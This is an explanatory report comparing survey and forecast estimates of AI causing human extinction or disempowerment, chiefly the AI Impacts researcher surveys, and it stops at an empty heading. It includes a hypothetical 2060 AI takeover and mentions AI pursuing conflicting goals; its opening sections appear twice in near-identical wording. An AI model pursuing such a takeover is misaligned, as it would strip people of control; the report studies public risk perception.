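# How likely people think it is that AI will overthrow humanity: public, crowd and expert estimates compared

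## What the estimates are about and who makes them

The most extreme harm that AI safety researchers discuss is that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or take control of the world from it. Since 2016, academics, polling organisations and forecasting groups have asked many kinds of people how likely this is, and the typical answers range from far below 1% to 50% or more. The answers vary partly because people disagree and partly because researchers asked different people different questions, so two estimates that seem to conflict may both be reasonable answers to the questions asked.

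AI might cause such a disaster in several ways. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, sort them by cause. People may use AI as a weapon, for instance to design a virus. An AI system may pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted from it. Or AI may spread through the economy and government until humans no longer control either, without anyone planning it. Some survey questions cover all of these causes and others only one. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some respondents about a disaster due to "future AI advances", which includes a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus. They asked others about human "inability to control" advanced AI, which excludes such an attack.

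### The outcomes

Extinction means that no humans are left, or nearly none. Forecasters like a firm limit, because otherwise they could disagree about whether a few survivors still count as extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about a 2022 forecasting contest, gives the contest's limit as a world population below 5,000.

Forecasters in the same contest also estimated the chance of a milder outcome, a catastrophe, which the forecasting studies define as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. With about eight billion people alive, that is more than 800 million deaths. Such an event may never have happened in recorded history. Astral Codex Ten points out that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades. The 1918 influenza was fast enough, but its 50 to 100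 million deaths were less than 6% of the people then living. Grey and Segerie use the word more loosely. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of humanity and recovery remains possible, and they include the 1918 influenza among their examples.

Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. It is usually called an AI takeover if AI systems hold that control, but a permanent human dictatorship would also count as disempowerment. Grey and Segerie use "existential risk" for both extinction and permanent disempowerment, because humanity would never recover its full potential after either. Grace and colleagues also combine the two, in a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents give one number for both outcomes, so readers can't tell how likely respondents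 think each one is.

Asking about separate outcomes can change the answer a good deal. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out the separate estimates that Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, published in 2023. He gave an AI takeover a 22% chance, but put only 11% on most humans dying because of one. On his numbers, roughly half of all takeovers would leave most people alive, at least for the first ten years after powerful AI arrives. He also put 46% on humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" in some way within those ten years. Any of these three figures could reasonably be reported as his estimate of an AI disaster.

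Some well-known estimates are for a vaguer outcome. Surveys of AI researchers have asked respondents to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The best is "extremely good", such as people soon flourishing far more than they do now, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example, so respondents decide for themselves what else is bad enough. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), by AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, reports that questions added as a check, which named extinction or disempowerment outright, got similar medians. The group guessed that much of the "extremely bad" share stood for disasters on that scale. The five-way question also tells respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist at some point. Each answer is therefore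 a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes something else happens first. Anyone who doubts that such machines will ever exist should give a lower figure without that assumption.

The other vague outcome comes from opinion polling. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults, concerns the possibility that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". This is broader than human extinction because a threat can exist without being realized, as the threat of nuclear war has for decades.

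An imagined case shows how far these wordings lie apart. Suppose that in 2060 AI systems run every army, bank and power grid, and no vote or order by any human can alter what they do, then or ever. Nobody died in the change, and people live in comfort. Whether this counts as the disaster depends on the question:

| Outcome in the question | Does the 2060 case count? |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left | No |
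| More than 10% of people dead within five years | No |
| AI takeover | Yes |
| Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (Grace and colleagues) | Yes, unless the respondent thinks a comfortable life is not "similarly severe" |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" (AI Impacts) | The respondent decides; some might even call it good |
| AI could "potentially threaten human survival" (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Unclear: everyone survived, but under systems with the power to kill them |

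Someone who felt sure that this future was coming and would last could consistently answer 0% to the first two questions and 100% to the third. Conversely, if a small group used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people within a year, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would be neither extinct nor disempowered. The questions also cover different periods. Some stop at 2100, some cover the next hundred years, and some have no end date, so a takeover in 2300 would count only in the last kind.

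In conversation and in the press, people often skip these distinctions and speak of "p(doom)", one person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe for humanity. Grey and Segerie note that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that many experts who state a p(doom) don't give a time frame.

### The people who answer

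Five groups supply nearly all the estimates, and each has some claim to attention and some obvious weakness.

Polling and survey companies recruit members of the general public and try to find a sample that resembles the whole adult population, so the answers show what a country thinks. Most respondents have no special knowledge of AI and no practice in giving small probabilities, and pollsters usually ask how worried they are rather than how likely they think an AI takeover is.

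Self-selected crowds are people who choose to take part, such as the audience at a lecture on AI risk or the users of a website where anyone can register and make predictions. They may know more than the average adult, but their reasons for taking part can distort the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* illustrates this problem.

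## What the estimates are about and who makes them

The most extreme harm that AI safety researchers discuss is that AI could wipe out humanity or take control of the world from it. Since 2016, academics, polling organisations and forecasting groups have asked many kinds of people how likely this is, and the typical answers range from far below 1% to 50% or more. Part of this spread comes from disagreement and part from researchers asking different people different questions, so two estimates that seem to conflict may both be reasonable answers to the questions asked.

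AI might cause such a disaster in more than one way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, sorts the possibilities by cause. People may use AI as a weapon, for instance to design a virus. An AI system may pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted from it. Or AI may spread through the economy and government until humans no longer control either, without anyone having planned it. Some survey questions cover all of these causes and others only one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, asked some respondents about a disaster due to "future AI advances", which includes a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus. It asked others about human "inability to control" advanced AI, which excludes such an attack.

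### The outcomes

Extinction means that no humans are left, or nearly none. Forecasters like a firm limit, so that they can agree on whether a few survivors would still count as extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about a 2022 forecasting contest, reports that the contest defined extinction as a world population below 5,000.

The same contest also covered a milder outcome, a catastrophe, which the forecasting studies define as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. With about eight billion people on Earth, that is more than 800 million deaths. Such an event may never have happened in recorded history. According to Astral Codex Ten, Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades. The 1918 influenza killed its victims within five years, but its 50 to 100 million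 deaths were less than 6% of the people then living. Grey and Segerie use the word more loosely, calling a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of humanity and recovery remains possible, and the 1918 influenza is one of their examples.

Disempowerment is the outcome in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. It is usually called an AI takeover if AI systems hold that control, but a human dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would also count as disempowerment. Grey and Segerie group extinction and permanent disempowerment as "existential risk" because humanity would never recover its full potential after either. Grace and colleagues also combine them, in a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so each respondent gives one number for both and readers can't separate the two estimates.

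Asking about each outcome separately can change the answer a good deal. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out separate estimates that Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, published in 2023. He gave an AI takeover a 22% chance, but put only 11% on most humans dying because of one. On his numbers, most people would survive roughly half of all takeovers, at least for the first ten years after powerful AI arrives. He also put 46% on humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" in some way within those ten years. Any of these three figures could reasonably be reported as his estimate of an AI disaster.

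One well-known result concerns a vaguer outcome. The surveys of AI researchers have asked respondents to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The best is "extremely good", such as people soon flourishing far more than they do now, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example here, and each respondent decides what else is bad enough. AI Impacts, the research group behind those surveys, reports in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) that it added questions naming extinction or disempowerment and got similar medians. The group guessed that much of the "extremely bad" share stood for disasters on that scale. The five-way question also tells respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist at some point, so each answer is a conditional forecast, a probability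 given on the assumption that something else happens first. Anyone who doubts that such machines will ever exist should give a lower figure without that assumption.

The other vague outcome is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults, which concerns the possibility that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". This is broader than human extinction, because a threat to survival can exist without being carried out, as the threat of nuclear war has for decades.

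An imagined case shows how far these wordings lie apart. Suppose that in 2060 AI systems run every army, bank and power grid, and no vote or order by any human can alter what they do, then or ever. Nobody died in the change, and people live in comfort. Whether this counts as the disaster depends on the question:

| Outcome in the question | Does the 2060 case count? |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left | No |
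| More than 10% of people dead within five years | No |
| AI takeover | Yes |
| Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (Grace and colleagues) | Yes, unless the respondent thinks a comfortable life falls short of "similarly severe" |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" (AI Impacts) | The respondent decides; some might even call it good |
| AI could "potentially threaten human survival" (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Unclear: everyone survived, but under systems with the power to kill them |

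Someone who was sure that this future was coming and would last could consistently answer 0% to the first two questions and 100% to the one about a takeover. Conversely, if a small group used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people within a year, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would be neither extinct nor disempowered. The questions also have different deadlines. Some stop at 2100, some cover the next hundred years, and some have no end date, so a takeover in 2300 would count only in those with no end date.

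In conversation and in the press, people often skip these distinctions and speak of "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe for humanity. Grey and Segerie note that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that many experts who give a p(doom) don't specify a time frame.

### The people who answer

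Polling firms and survey companies survey the general public and try to find a sample that resembles the whole adult population, so the answers show what a country thinks. Most respondents have no special knowledge of AI and little practice in giving small probabilities. Pollsters more often ask how worried they are about an AI takeover than how likely they think it is.

Self-selected crowds are people who choose to take part, such as the audience at a lecture on AI risk or the users of a prediction website open to anyone. They may know more than the average adult, but their reasons for taking part can skew the result. For example, people who expect nothing bad from AI are less likely to attend a talk about its risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% band,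 while AI researchers had given a median of 5% on a similar question. The wording and date differed slightly, but the paper also names self-selection as a likely reason for the gap.

Superforecasters are generalists who made very accurate predictions in past forecasting tournaments. That record is the best evidence of skill that any of these groups has, but it comes from short-range questions, usually about events a year or so away. A superforecaster may also know no more about AI than any other well-read person.

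Grace and colleagues invited AI researchers who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences in the previous year to take their survey. They acknowledge that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Someone who trains image classifiers may have thought hard about neural networks but very little about how governments would react to a dangerous AI system.

People who work on AI risk have thought about whether AI could overthrow humanity, often for years. In forecasting studies they are usually among the "domain experts", whom the organisers choose for their knowledge of a subject, regardless of their forecasting record. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 contest, reports that these experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, above all about AI in the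 long run. Their knowledge may explain the difference, but people who already feared AI may also have been more likely to choose the job, just as people who thought it would kill everyone may have been less likely to go into building it. The two explanations are hard to separate because careers are not assigned at random. The groups also overlap, since some AI researchers work on risk and many people in both groups use forecasting sites.

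### What a median is, and what a share of people is

Most studies boil their answers down to a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer once all of them stand in order, and the mean is the ordinary average. On this subject the two can lie far apart. Take ten invented people who give the following chances of extinction:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80%

The median of the ten answers is 5%, halfway between the fifth and the sixth. The answers add up to 174, so the mean is 17.4%. If the last person's answer drops from 80% to 10%, the mean falls to 10.4% and the median stays at 5%. A few very high answers can therefore raise the mean without changing the median. Neither figure is the single correct one, since the median describes a typical member of the group, while the mean also reflects how high the highest answers are. That matters to a reader who thinks the few who gave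 high answers might be right.

A median of 5% does not mean that 5% of people expect extinction. In the invented group, only one person in ten, the one at 80%, thinks extinction more likely than not, while four in ten put the chance at 10% or higher. AI Impacts warns against the same misreading of its 2022 survey, in which the median researcher put 5% on an "extremely bad" outcome, but nearly half of the respondents gave 10% or more and 9% gave at least 50%. The mean can also hide disagreement. It is 5% if a hundred people all say 5%, and also if five are certain of extinction and the other ninety-five rule it out.

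The share of people who worry about AI can also be mistaken for a probability. Quinnipiac University Poll finds that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but nobody can work out from that figure how likely the event is. A patient with a 1% chance of dying in an operation may be very concerned, and someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 30% but expects it in two centuries may not worry at all. Grace and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked researchers how much concern various AI scenarios deserved. Researchers could choose "extreme concern" because a scenario seemed likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and Grace and colleagues couldn't tell which from the data.

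### Calibration

Probability estimates are usually tested for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often such events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on about ten of them, she is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on thirty, her estimates were too low. The test needs many days because a single wet day is consistent with a 10% chance of rain.

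Nobody can yet run that test on a forecast of extinction or takeover. Neither event has happened, many of the deadlines are as far off as 2100, and there is only one humanity to observe, compared with the weather forecaster's hundred days. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

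Even waiting until 2100 would do little to show which estimates were better. Suppose one person gives extinction by then a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. People could compare the two estimates only if humanity survived. The first person would then have given the actual outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%, so the evidence would favour the first by a factor of only 1.1.

But forecasters and researchers have also answered shorter-range questions, such as how well AI systems would score on a given test by a given year. Forecasters call such a question resolved once the outcome is known, and anyone can then score the predictions. If a group did badly, that is some reason to doubt its longer-range forecasts. Good results show skill over a few years, but no one has been able to test whether that skill carries over to a question about human survival.

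## The surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. These surveys are the source of the claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction. The 5% figure is correct, but the claim slightly misstates the outcome, because none of the questions was about extinction alone.

The main forerunner of these surveys was *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, for which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned AI experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts gave about a one in three chance that the arrival of machines with human-level abilities would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, a much wider category than extinction.

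### How the surveys worked

Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2022 the team invited a random half of the previous year's authors (another survey had the other half), and 738 people replied, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, gathered about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of these, 2,778 people replied, or 15%. The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher than in 2023. Authors from the four new venues answered much like those from the original two, so adding them shouldn't distort comparisons between years.

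The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents could take $50 or donate it to charity for completing a survey that took about 16 minutes. The team first tested this offer on a small group, which replied much more often than a similar group offered no payment. The team also sent at least four reminders.

The survey software showed each respondent a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey short and let the team compare wordings. Random groups should hold similar views, so if one group gives clearly higher answers than another, the wording is the likely cause.

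Every respondent got the five-way question, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" at one end. Near the end of the survey, each also got one of three questions about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". About half got a general question, on the probability of "future AI advances" causing this at any time. A quarter got a 100-year question, which added "within the next 100 years". The remaining quarter got a control question, which gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

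### What the researchers answered

The results for 2023, from Grace and colleagues, were:

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: "future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 100-year: the same, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Control: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
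| Five-way: "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The mean answer to the general question is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates. Even so, 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

The mean estimate for the next 100 years is almost nine-tenths of the mean with no deadline, so researchers who worry about a disaster mostly expect it within a century, if it comes at all.

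The five-way answers are harder to reconcile with the rest. The question covers more outcomes than the others and assumes very capable machines, which should raise the answer. Yet nearly the same people averaged 9% on this question and between 16% and 17% across the other three. In answering those three, some may have been thinking of disasters from AI well short of human level. A likelier reason is that people must divide 100% among five outcomes in the five-way question, so any increase in "extremely bad" has to reduce another outcome, while a question about extinction alone lists no other outcomes. Grace and colleagues call the answers to all four questions close, which is true of the medians but not of the means.

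It is also unclear how much of each estimate refers to literal extinction. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. She deliberately combined extinction with disempowerment to cover every outcome that would effectively end humanity. The answers therefore don't support a headline about a "5% risk of extinction".

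Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the medians for the general and control questions were the same in 2022 and 2023. The average for an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner. In 2022 they gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task by 2060, and in 2023 by 2047. Since 2016, the median for an "extremely good" outcome has changed more than the median for an "extremely bad" one, dropping from 20% to 10% by 2022 and staying there in 2023.

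The researchers gave these answers in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, although the journal version came out in October 2025. The team ran another round in 2024. AI Impacts was still promising its results "soon" on 31 October 2025, but they don't seem to have appeared.

Researchers' opinions may well have shifted since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, only 35% chose a slower one. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, and support for slowing down can't be converted into a probability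 of extinction.

### The control question

The median answer was 10% for the control question but only 5% for the general question. The probability for the general question can't be lower, because it covers every case the control question covers, as well as deliberate misuse of AI. If humans die out because they can't control advanced AI systems, then future AI advances have caused their extinction. The researchers' answers were therefore inconsistent as a group, although no respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one of these questions.

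Part of the gap arises because people like round numbers, which leaves few answers between 5% and 10%, so a small shift can make the median jump. On the general question, half the answers were 5% or lower and 47% were 10% or higher, so at most 3% fell in between and the median was 5%. On the control question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, and the median was 10%. The means are a better guide to the size of the gap. The mean was 19.4% on the control question, about a fifth higher than the 16.2% on the general question.

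That still leaves a difference in the wrong direction, and chance is a poor explanation for it because it appeared in two surveys in a row. If wording had no effect, a gap in the means as large as the one in 2023 would occur less than one time in a hundred, given the number of respondents and the spread of their answers. The control question also had the higher mean in 2022, by 20.5% to 15.7%, though chance could more easily have produced that result because each group had only about 150 people.

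A better explanation is that a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found such an effect in the 1980s. They asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people, and another group how likely such a flood was after an earthquake in California. The second group gave higher estimates, although an earthquake in California is only one of the ways such a flood could happen. Similarly, the question about "human inability to control" AI gives respondents a story, which they have to think of themselves when asked about "future AI advances".

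Some respondents may instead have misread the control question as "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" That reading would encourage a higher estimate because it assumes that control has been lost. The team had tested its questions by asking people to talk through them aloud, so misreadings shouldn't be very common, but even a few per cent of respondents would be enough to shift this median. Asking the same people both questions side by side would help to separate the two explanations. Respondents who had misread the control question would explain their mistake, while those who hadn't thought of a way extinction could happen would raise their answer to the general question.

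The contradiction also affects which number to quote. AI Impacts argues that the typical researcher must put the overall risk at 5% or more, because the median for the risk within 100 years is 5%, and the risk over all time can't be smaller. By the same logic, the overall risk can't be smaller than the risk from loss of control, which has a median of 10%. The group's 5% is the more cautious figure, but the researchers' answers don't show whether it is the right one.

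Changes of wording had much larger effects elsewhere in the survey than the difference between 5% and 10%. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but for every *occupation* they gave the same chance by 2116, 69 years later. Yet an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Zvi discusses the 2023 results in *AI Impacts Survey* under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

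Some people suspect that respondents who type "5%" mean something far smaller, because they aren't used to thinking about rare events. In another study, college graduates gave vastly lower estimates when they had to answer in odds and had first seen examples of unlikely events. AI Impacts doubts that this explains the researchers' answers. Someone whose real guess was one in a million would probably type 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and they can't all have meant a tiny number. The argument is reasonable, but none of these surveys made researchers answer in odds, so they don't show whether that format would lower the researchers' estimates too.

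### Whether the questions invite alarm

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In his view, asking researchers for the probability that AI causes extinction promotes the idea that it might.

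He has a point about prompting. Someone who has never considered whether AI could end humanity may well enter a small number out of politeness or caution when asked for a percentage. But on the five-way question, 36% of respondents gave 0% to at least one of the two extreme outcomes, so many were willing to rule an outcome out. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example.

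An open question avoids the problem because it doesn't suggest a particular danger to respondents. In 2025, a team at University College London (UCL) used one to ask more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. Writing for the team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says the survey suggests that they are not.

The two surveys can both be right, because a top worry, like the concern in an opinion poll, is not a probability. A researcher might think that AI is certain to flood the internet with fake videos and has a 5% chance of ending humanity. She could easily name the fake videos as her main worry because they are already here, and the UCL team would not know about her 5% estimate.

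The 2023 survey suggests that many real researchers think like this. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven dangers deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A scenario close to an AI takeover, in which powerful systems with mistaken aims leave people less say in decisions, came tenth when ranked by "extreme" concern alone. 55% also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. So researchers can rank a takeover near the bottom of their worries and think the public is confused about AI, while the typical one still gives extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance. The UCL survey is therefore good evidence of what researchers worry about, but weak evidence of how likely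 they think the worst case is.

AI Impacts has also criticised the UCL survey's methods. Only 4% of the people invited took part, the organisers left out about a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and they chose whom to invite in a way that outsiders can't check. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but with a response rate of 4%, the people who replied could differ a lot from those who didn't.

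### Who replied and who stayed away

The 15% response rate also leaves a lot of room for selection bias. If worried researchers were more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI, the results would overstate how worried researchers are overall.

The suspicion of selection bias goes back at least to 2022. In a comment on *2022 ai expert survey results*, the post that announced that year's figures, a reader pointed out that the survey carried the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about AI, and asked whether this had attracted like-minded people. The reply was that there didn't seem to be any data on selection bias. AI Impacts later said that it had tried invitations with various combinations of logos in 2022, and that all of them got response rates of 8–9% before reminders. The group admits that this was not a careful experiment.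 A logo could also change who replies without changing how many people do.

A small response bias could move the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% or more. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, slightly under half of all the researchers invited would give 5% or more, and the true median would be below 5%. A ratio of that size is plausible, since women and researchers with over 1,000 citations both replied at only about two-thirds of the usual rate. But even a strong bias wouldn't make the worry rare. If those who gave 5% or more had been three times as likely to reply, they would still make up about three in ten of all the researchers invited.

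The main concern is whether opinions about AI risk affected who took part, and the team looked for signs of this in the 2023 survey in several ways. It used public information about people's careers to compare 369 who had replied with 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who hadn't, but they gave the same median as academics on the extinction questions, 5%. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, so their absence would pull the overall figure down. Very senior people were a little less pessimistic. Of those with twenty or more years in their field, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, ten percentage points fewer than among all respondents.

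People quitting the 2023 survey can't have changed its results much. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. AI Impacts calculated that even if the least worried 5% had dropped out, and another 5% had then skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Dropouts could have biased the 2022 survey more, because 27% of its respondents didn't finish.

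In the most telling check, the team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10% chose "a great deal", so committed campaigners can't have been a large part of the sample. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole group. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote their views on it, particularly when the invitation doesn't mention it.

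That rules out the idea that activists produced the 5%, but not subtler kinds of bias. A researcher who finds talk about the far future silly may ignore the invitation without having thought much about extinction, and Dietterich shows that some people refuse because of what the questions are about. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why, and two of the twelve who answered gave reasons of this kind, including a fear that attention to long-term risks would distract from existing problems. AI Impacts accepts that twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to support a conclusion. It suggests that a better test would be to pay some researchers far more than $50, because the money would bring in people who would otherwise not take part, and a difference in their answers would reveal the bias.

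Some critics also suspect that the team shaped the survey to please its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The team replies that it paid much of the money to respondents to make the sample less biased, and that funding for this kind of work was easy to find anyway.

Comparison with an outside survey is more useful here than any of the internal checks. In 2019 a largely different team asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML a similar five-way question. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 took part, and their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. The team had changed the definition of the machines, so wording may explain some of the difference from the AI Impacts results. Still, a median of about 2% is what one might expect if worried researchers were moderately overrepresented in the AI Impacts samples. Together, the surveys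 suggest that the typical AI researcher's estimate is in the low single digits or a little higher, and that a large minority would give 10% or more.

### A different set of experts

Which experts are asked matters more than any of these biases. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

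The closest match among the AI Impacts questions is the one with a limit of 100 years:

| | AI researchers, October 2023 | AI safety leaders, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 655 | 59 |
| Period | Next 100 years | Before 2100 |
| Median | 5% | 25% |
| Mean | 14.4% | 34% |

The safety leaders' median is five times as high, even though their question covered a period about a quarter shorter. Their question also didn't require the disempowerment to be "severe", which may have raised their estimates a little. AI progressed rapidly in the more than two years between the surveys, and some of the researchers would surely answer differently now. Neither difference looks big enough to explain a factor of five, especially as the researchers' medians stayed the same between 2022 and 2023 while they came to expect much faster progress in AI.

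Perhaps the leaders know more about the danger. The 2023 survey provides some support for this. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of very capable machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about these impacts. But 9% is still far below 25%. Grace and colleagues also warn that some of their respondents may have thought a lot about a risk because they were already concerned. That must apply even more strongly to people at a summit on existential risk.

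Different expectations about timing may also be part of the explanation. The typical safety leader gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The AI researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 of a stricter milestone, machines that are better and cheaper than humans at every task. Someone who expects such systems within seven years has less reason to hope that anyone will learn to control them in time.

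## The researchers' question put to a lecture audience and to language models

Two studies in 2026 reused the general question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. The median was roughly 50% among the audience at a Harvard book talk, polled before the talk, and 10% among a large collection of language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

### The Harvard audience

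On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for the last 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous poll that the two men ran before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

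Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)" to "Above 95% (near certain)", whereas the researchers had typed a percentage. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and in the 60–80% range afterwards. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. If every answer counts as the midpoint of its range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, while the median rose by 20 percentage points. The median rose more because it can only move by a whole range, which happens once enough people have crossed a boundary.

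People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Had heard the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing.) Familiarity had no clear link with people's estimates before the talk, so the event itself seems to have made the groups' estimates differ. The simplest explanation is that people learn little from hearing an argument they already know. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have learned more from the objections Kestin raised, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human values. But the fall among the experts comes from two people out of ten, and the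 experts were self-described.

The audience also became surer of its answers. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%, and newcomers gained the most confidence. People who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had genuinely changed their minds. They may have, but a persuasive speaker would have the same effect whether or not he was right. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test in which members of the American public read arguments that AI is dangerous. Adding counterarguments reversed the direction in which opinions moved. At Harvard, Kestin did put objections to Soares, who was there to answer them, but no opponent was present to argue the other side.

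A debate with speakers on both sides seems to have had less effect. The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reports that 3% of the audience changed their opinions at a debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The comparison is loose, because that audience voted for or against a motion. A rise in someone's estimate from 50% to 70% would have counted as a change at Harvard, but might well not have changed their vote at the debate.

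### Who came, and what they had to assume

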